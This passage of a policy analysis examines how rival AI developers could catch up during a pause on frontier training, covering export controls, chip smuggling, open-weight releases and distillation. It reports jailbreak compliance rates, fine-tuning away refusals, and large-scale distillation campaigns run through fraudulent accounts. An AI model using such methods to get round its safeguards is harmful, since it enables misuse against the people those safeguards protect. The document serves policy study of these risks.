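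Copying an advance is easier than inventing it, and outsiders have sometimes done so quickly. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than earlier software. A small academic team came fairly close within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Its program scored 80 on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and probably took less compute to train.

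Yet copying doesn't remove the need for compute. A follower who learns a new method on the day of its release may still need about three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply adopt finished methods. The leaders also copy from the followers, especially those who publish. Ho thinks distillation gives followers a larger advantage than either inventing or copying, but doubts that all three together make up for a tenfold gap.

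Ho was writing about followers competing with leaders who keep advancing. During a pause, his doubts that followers can out-invent the leaders apply mainly after the followers reach the point where the leaders stopped.

### Who would make the discoveries

All the efficiency estimates come from years in which every major developer was working. A pause would stop some of those developers, and nobody has measured how much of the progress they contribute. Suppose the paused companies had been responsible for half of a sixfold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gain would be about 2.4-fold a year, and a follower with fixed compute would need 37 months instead of 19 to close a 16-fold gap.

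A ban on large training runs alone would slow the paused companies less than a cap on total compute or a limit on AI-assisted research. Their researchers could keep running smaller experiments, possibly with more compute than before, since none would be going to the next big model.

Whatever they discovered would still have to reach the followers. According to AI Futures Project, this normally happens even without espionage, because companies read each other's papers, study each other's products and hire each other's researchers. American companies already publish little about their best models, so much of the transfer depends on products and people. A pause would leave fewer new products to study, but researchers who moved abroad, as Belrose expected, would take their knowledge with them.

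Chinese developers would also keep learning from one another. According to Chan, many of them publish detailed technical reports along with their weights, and American researchers recognise some of that work as new. Z.ai, for example, learned about DeepSeek's method without help from an American company.

It is less clear that they would keep publishing as they caught up with the leader. A follower gains users and a reputation by publishing and gives away little that the leader lacks, whereas a leader gives away more. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and that Meta has become less enthusiastic about openness. Baidu, however, became more open after DeepSeek's success.

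If Chinese developers stopped publishing during a pause, each would have to do more of its own research, and their overall progress would slow. American companies would also know less about how close their rivals were, and would have fewer new methods to draw on when they resumed.

### China's computing power at the end of 2026

The ratio of 16 comes from a large gap in production, partly offset by purchases of foreign chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have banned exports of it to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory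 in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026.

Older machines can still produce useful chips, but at a higher cost. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of the advanced chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's best chip at the time was a third as fast as Nvidia's. Developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented, and many preferred to train models on Nvidia chips and run the finished models on Huawei's.

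Domestic production has grown since then. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, Chan testified, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller competitor, planned 500,000. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Low yields could keep them from meeting these targets.

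For now China depends mostly on American technology. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. The rules on buying them have moved in both directions:

- In April 2025 the American government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July Nvidia said that it would get them.
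- In January 2026 the government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. This time Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers.
- Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. Nvidia designed these for gaming and design work, and they fall just below the export limits.

Smugglers bring more chips into China. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

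Chinese companies get access to advanced chips mainly by renting them, which is legal. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using the same chips in a foreign data centre. Tencent has a contract with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers to train a model. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

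The 16-fold ratio may be fairly new. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5, and expected little change through 2027. The two figures may count different chips, and in April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the gap in compute hadn't changed much. But if the ratio did rise from 5 to 16, the lag formula implies that Chinese developers will fall about five months further behind as American companies put their new chips to use.

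A national ratio also doesn't measure the gap between the largest single projects on each side. AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15 percent of the world's total in 2024, and that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. A Chinese government determined to overtake a paused rival could pool its companies' chips. If it pooled all of them against an American leader with a fifth of American compute, the ratio would be 3.2 instead of 16. With a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms and no new chips, the catch-up time would fall from 19 months to eight. Pooling every chip is unrealistic because Chinese companies need chips to serve their customers, but the calculation suggests that concentrating existing chips could matter as much as acquiring new ones.

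### Export controls as a brake

Export controls are the main tool for limiting the growth of a follower's computing power during a pause. If China lost all its American chips, which make up two-thirds of its computing power, the ratio would triple from 16 to 48, close to the 50-fold difference in production. This would add 12 months to the catch-up time if efficiency tripled each year, seven months if it rose sixfold and three if it rose 60-fold. These figures are upper limits, because export controls can't remove chips that are already in China.

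Some evidence suggests that the existing controls have held Chinese developers back. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chan, who is sceptical about relying on controls, agrees that they have slowed China in the near term. Blablová and Rahman expected the shortage of good chips to put Chinese developers at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

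Chinese models are only about half a year behind despite the controls, but the lag might have been even shorter without them, so it doesn't show that the controls failed. Money may matter more than the controls, however. AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the higher price accounts for only about two months of lag, and the lower spending for about six. The two causes are hard to separate, though, since companies may spend less because they can't buy the chips they want.

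Chan's main concern is that the controls, which persuaded Chinese leaders to build a complete domestic chip industry, may speed that industry's growth in the long run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for selling China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. 80,000 Hours points out that this argument suits his business, but Chan, who doesn't sell chips, shares part of the concern. AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it became strict.

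Controls therefore work much better for a pause of one or two years than for a pause of ten. They do little against followers who only need to train an existing model further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. They also don't reduce the access effect, because better algorithms make the chips already in China more useful every year.

A pause could weaken export controls. Amazon has said that it won't be able to meet demand for the computing power it rents out in 2026 or 2027, so chips not sold to China quickly sell elsewhere. If American companies had to stop large training runs, some of that demand would disappear. Nvidia would have more reason to press for exports, and owners of foreign data centres would have more capacity to rent to Chinese customers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the extra chips and rentals let a Chinese developer increase its compute fivefold a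 year, it would reach the paused frontier in 12 months instead of 30.

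## Catching up through open-weight releases

A follower that is short of chips has to wait for better algorithms before it can train a model as good as today's best. If another developer publishes the weights of such a model, the follower can use it without waiting, and so can a criminal group or a university that could never have afforded to train it.

### What a release hands over

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately, train it further for a new purpose and share the altered version. The download doesn't include the training data, data-preparation software or training code. Most of China's leading AI companies publish weights but keep the rest private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A release also doesn't give users access to the developer's researchers or its next model, so a group that relies on downloads stops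 getting better models when the releases stop.

A developer can still improve the model it has. In late November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports Z.ai's claim that a new design makes it as good as models roughly three to four times its size. A skilled outside developer could try something similar with downloaded weights.

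A pause that begins after an open-weight release doesn't stop people from running the copies they already have. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. By contrast, Anthropic was able to withdraw two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after the American Commerce Department told it on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to them. As Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

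### Who gains

Small groups gain the most from open-weight releases, because they have no other way to get a strong model that nobody supervises. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Other developers use open weights as a starting point. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the American Congress, reports that by March 2026 people had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series on Hugging Face. DeepSeek built the smaller versions of R1 on open models from Alibaba and Meta. A developer near the frontier gains less from a rival's weights because it already has a comparable model. Open releases therefore do more to spread existing capabilities than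 to give anyone the lead. But if a company on the pausing side published a frontier model, every follower would be able to catch up at once.

Open weights also help defenders and researchers. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and the developer can't later change or discontinue that model. AISI adds that some safety research, including work by its own staff, requires access to the weights.

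### The hardware needed to run an open model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. Storing them at 4 bits each halves this, usually with some loss of quality.

The table shows the smallest hardware that could hold each of three model sizes. It is based on 288 GB of memory for Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, and 32 GB for the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Running a model also takes some working memory, so the real requirements are higher.

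| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Five B300 chips |
| GLM-5.2 | About 700 billion | 700 GB | 350 GB | Two B300 chips |
| A small open model | 40 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | One RTX 5090 |

Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight. One server can hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, and two can hold it at 8 bits. That is a lot of equipment for a private person to buy, but renting it is affordable. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, a server would cost $40 an hour.

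Many users don't need their own hardware, because the developers also sell access cheaply. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with comparable closed models. But users of these services give up some privacy, and the provider can block them.

The smallest models run on hardware that people already own. An Epoch analysis that Longterm Wiki reproduces estimates that models running on a single RTX 5090, a card that cost less than $2,500, matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

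The finding rests on four measures of general ability, none of which tests long cyberattacks. Mozilla's September 2026 results also showed the best single-processor model well behind the leaders. By the end of a one-year pause, models on gaming cards would probably match the paused frontier models at answering questions, but it is much less clear that they would match them at carrying out a complicated attack.

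### How well the safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Tests of an open model's safeguards therefore measure only how easy the model is to misuse while its refusals are intact.

Government testers have found some improvement in the safeguards on Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. The model also answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though still much more often than American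 ones.

GLM-5.2 was less cautious when the request didn't sound malicious, and it never refused in 10 tasks that involved building exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

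Removing a skill before release is more durable than training a model to refuse. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive cyber material out of training makes misuse harder but doesn't eliminate the risk. A determined user could try to train the skill back in.

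These efforts complicate estimates of how far behind open models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out, but if Moonshot did weaken its offensive skills, hackers got less from the release than one would expect from that number. Some Chinese developers withheld or weakened dangerous capabilities in 2026, which is evidence that they are not always the less careful ones. However, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still had weaker safeguards than the American models the institutes tested.

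### Whether Chinese releases would continue

How far new capabilities spread during an American pause would depend heavily on whether Chinese developers kept releasing their models' weights. They have had good commercial reasons to do so. ChinaTalk explains that openness cost them revenue but won them trust, recognition and users around the world. Luong adds that Chinese consumers are less willing than others to pay for software, so a developer gives up less revenue by releasing a model openly than it would elsewhere.

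The Chinese government wants AI in factories, laboratories and public services. Cheap open models help with that and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging openness, but the next point in his speech was about security and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Earlier that month, analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that a change in regulation might be close.

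A change came on 16 October, when two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of any model that met one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that.
- It had at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models did at the time, including Kimi K3.
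- It ranked in the world's top 10 on any of several measures, such as performance, usage or safety. This could apply to almost every leading Chinese model.

The draft is milder than these conditions suggest. It exempts weights that are already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. Developers had to register planned exports immediately, but DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the process by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to state television said companies could carry on "as usual". In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases, though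 it isn't doing so now.

The proposal may speed up some releases. It exempts published models, so ChinaTalk expects developers to have a reason to publish large ones before the rules become final.

A long American pause would probably weaken Chinese developers' reasons for releasing their model weights. Developers whose models passed the paused frontier would give away more by publishing them, and those models would clearly count as world-leading under the proposed rules. Open releases therefore seem likely to continue until Chinese models reach the paused frontier, but are less certain after that. If these releases stopped, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly to small groups.

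Open-weight releases may become less frequent anyway. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship could slip into 2027, and that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, could take 12 months or more if it loses access to the chips it rents abroad. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some foreign data centres need American permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese companies.

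### Companies that have changed their minds

Releasing a model's weights is a business decision, and several companies have reversed it. Alibaba built one of the world's most downloaded families of open models, then introduced its newest flagship in late 2026 without releasing the weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly for open models in 2024, but by late 2025 there were reports that the company's next flagship might be closed. Meta partly returned to openness in August 2026, when it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*).

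OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but sold access to GPT-3 and its successors. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, while keeping its strongest models closed. The French company Mistral released its first models with open weights, kept its first large model closed in 2024 and published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

All these companies changed course for their own reasons, without any pause, so there is little basis for confidence that a particular developer will still publish its best models in two years. It is much safer to predict that at least one developer will publish strong ones.

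### Whether a paused country would restrict its own releases

The American government has more power over American releases than over Chinese ones, but the law is unsettled. The directive of June 2026 shows that the government can act quickly against a model a company hosts, but weights may be harder to regulate. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech under the American constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech even if they are not.

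The US government may not want to restrict open-weight models. In July Lambert warned that vague federal oversight could soon lead to a ban on frontier open models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had not banned even Chinese open models by mid-October. It appeared to prefer narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases, along with support for American open models.

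A ban on American releases alone would also achieve little at present. By Raschka's December count, the best American open-weight model was nearly three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so people who wanted the strongest open model would have downloaded the Chinese one even without a ban. The ban would matter if a leading American company planned to publish something close to its best model, but none had such plans.

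### The argument over openness

Supporters of open models say these models promote education, research and competition. Lambert (2026) collects the main texts in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*. One, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, found that open language models added very little to existing risks. Another argues that people regularly get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this has already done real harm, while the dangers of open models remain hypothetical. A pause would strengthen the competition argument, because the few companies that already had frontier models would face no new American rivals.

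Another argument is that restrictions can't last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares them with nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear weapons at least depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. No ingredient of an AI model stays scarce in the same way, because of the access effect described in the previous section.

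The 2024 finding is out of date, at least for cyberattacks. It concerned models that mainly produced text, whereas Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and four closed models had already completed the same attack. But the developers of those closed models can watch for attacks and cut off the attackers, which Moonshot can't do when people run Kimi K3's weights themselves.

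Developers can also choose levels of openness between fully open and fully closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model after a rigorous assessment of its risks. It found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for release decisions. The case for openness is strongest for models well behind the frontier, whose abilities are already widespread. If a model would give the public a new and dangerous capability, delaying its release by even a few months could help a great deal, but only if somebody uses the time.

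### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but the attackers can't yet do it. Toner agrees that trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever would fail, and would require ever more surveillance as the capability got cheaper. Defenders can still use the buffer to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm a given capability causes at a given level of spread, not just trying to limit the spread.

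To defend against cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological weapons, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

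The buffer for Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills lasted just under five months, from the model's announcement on 7 April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. During that time Anthropic let selected organizations use the model for defensive work. Governments issued warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encouraged organizations to improve their basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai reviewed its security and alerted organizations to flaws in their systems. These measures cover part of Toner's list, but improving security takes much longer than recommending it, and rebuilding the old systems of a hospital or water company can take years.

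Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier. Whether a pause helps depends on when it starts. Suppose researchers forecast a capability three months before the leaders build it, and open-weight developers match it five months after the leaders do. Defenders then have eight months to prepare.

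- If the leaders pause after building the capability, it still spreads in month eight, unless the pause also deprives followers of something they need.
- If the leaders pause for six months as soon as they see the forecast, and the followers depend entirely on copying them, it spreads in month 14.
- If the followers can get there alone, it spreads in month eight anyway. The leaders wouldn't have it until month nine, so defenders would have no chance to work with it first.

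An early pause can therefore nearly double the time for preparation or leave it unchanged, and either way defenders lose the model they would have used. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. Such planning is sensible with or without a pause, because new techniques can make models more dangerous even after people have downloaded them.

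Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, not rival states racing for the frontier or AI systems that escape human control. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems escaping control. Even for misuse, several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm the defenders. A pause that delays the next dangerous capability would at least give them more time to deal with existing threats.

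## Catching up through distillation

Anyone who can send questions to a closed model can save the answers and train another model on them, without needing the closed model's weights. A company that sells access to its best model therefore also supplies its competitors with training material. The Institute for Progress estimates that this has brought Chinese developers about six and a half months closer to the frontier than their own computing power would have. That estimate is indirect, and much of the other evidence comes from American companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

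### From questions to training

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer writes or generates questions about the skills it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then removes duplicates and obvious errors and trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

Language models write one token at a time, so the developer adjusts the student's weights until it finds each token of the teacher's answer more likely. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces

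loss = −[ln *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + ln *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where *p* is the probability the student gives to a token after seeing everything before it. The loss would be zero if the student were certain of every token the teacher wrote.

According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, developers use stronger models not only to answer questions but also to invent practice tasks, clean up training data and grade the student's work. Grading matters most for long tasks, such as converting a large piece of software into another programming language, because it takes a very capable model to judge whether the result is correct. All of this work runs on the teacher's hardware, which saves the follower's own chips for training.

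A teacher's most valuable output is its reasoning. Suppose a maths problem has the answer 204. The answer alone gives the student a token or two to imitate and doesn't show how to reach it. A 5,000-token record of the teacher's reasoning also shows how it broke the problem up, which approaches it abandoned and how it checked the result. This is why American developers usually hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary at most.

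Answers without reasoning are still useful for filtering. A developer that knows the right answer to a question can ask the teacher that question many times and train the student only on the reasoning that reaches the right answer. A teacher that solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

### What DeepSeek's small models learned

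DeepSeek published the clearest example of distillation. In January 2025, it released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller models trained on R1's outputs, including four based on Alibaba's Qwen. The training set had about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which showed reasoning. DeepSeek trained the smaller models only to imitate these examples, without reinforcement learning.

The table gives percentage scores from DeepSeek's paper on R1. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

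| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

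The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of R1's size, yet it scored within eight points of R1 on the competition problems. Even the smallest student scored about three times as high as GPT-4o, which got 9.3.

The smallest student's gains were narrow, though. It kept 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but only a quarter of it on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would score 25, it got 33.8. Small models have less room for facts, and imitating someone's reasoning doesn't supply the knowledge that the reasoning draws on. (The size comparison isn't perfectly clean, because DeepSeek started the two smallest students from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.)

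None of the students beat R1 on any of these tests. The conditions for distillation were also ideal, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and could collect as much of its full reasoning as it wanted.

DeepSeek then trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. It scored 47.0 on AIME, far below the distilled version's 72.6. For a small model, distillation was both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current capabilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

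### Why imitation tends to stop at the teacher's level

Most of this follows from the loss formula, which trains the student to write what the teacher would write, including the teacher's mistakes. Filtering removes many of the mistakes, and a student with several teachers can combine their strengths, so a student can sometimes do better than any one teacher does on average. But if no teacher ever solves a problem, the teachers can't provide correct examples for the student to learn from.

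A student can also look better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT, but on skills that the examples barely covered, the students had closed little or none of the gap. They had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. R1's students did much better on hard problems, probably because they learned from long reasoning and started from stronger models.

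Reinforcement learning doesn't have the same ceiling, because it strengthens whatever led to success, which may be an approach that no teacher has used. But a model learns very little from problems it never solves. If distillation first raises a model's success rate from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 10, the model needs an average of 10 attempts for each success instead of 1,000. Distillation therefore makes a follower's reinforcement learning much more efficient, but the follower still has to do some to pass the leader.

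Followers also need a large enough student model. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that the smaller a student is compared with its teacher, the less it gains. Export controls on chips make large students harder to train, so they limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

### The accusations of 2026

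The dispute is about distilling other companies' models without permission. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after R1's success. OpenAI repeated the complaint to Congress in February 2026. Google has described similar activity without naming anyone.

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.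 When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* puts the alleged extraction at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

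By September the list had grown to seven companies, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's counts in February and September.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
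| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times February's total, but they don't all measure training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, while saving at least some of the replies for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building simulated environments for training its models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller of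 American models behind a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations of the reseller's customers.

The American government has adopted the companies' view. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memorandum that blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to War on the Rocks, he warned that paid access to models had become an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property.

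### The replies

In July the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on restricted American chips in Thailand, and officials also accused the company of distillation. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Several Chinese developers dispute that they rely on distillation (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

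Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions because the account records are private. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for tighter export controls, and it said in its February post that the findings supported them. Still, the accusations are specific, and OpenAI and Google report similar activity on their own systems. Some Chinese specialists have also come close to confirming that distillation is common. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

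People also disagree about how much of this is wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) placed the February accusations in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Distillation itself is routine, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used it to build its open model Olmo 3. Anthropic objects to the scale, the concealment and the use of false identities and stolen payment details. But it doesn't sell Claude in China, so any use of Claude by a Chinese company would break its rules.

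For a pause, what the student model learns from its teacher matters more than the legal question. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that its own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. If the finding is right, a less careful developer could give its model such skills without asking the teacher any question that a safety filter would catch.

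### What distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation multiplies Chinese developers' effective compute by four, according to Heffernan's summary. A 16-fold compute advantage should produce a 13-month lead over Chinese developers, but tests show a lead of six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. Equal periods of time correspond to equal ratios of compute, so halving the lead is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, the square root of 16.

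This method attributes everything unexplained to distillation, so the result is very sensitive to the inputs. The table below keeps the institute's conversion rate, 13 months for a 16-fold gap, and changes the other numbers. The first row is the institute's estimate. The other rows are illustrations that use other estimates of the compute ratio and the lag.

| American compute advantage | Expected lead | Measured lead | Unexplained | Implied multiplier |
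|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 4 |
| 16-fold | 13 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 10.8 months | 6.5 months | 4.3 months | 2.5 |
| 5-fold | 7.5 months | 6.5 months | 1 month | 1.25 |

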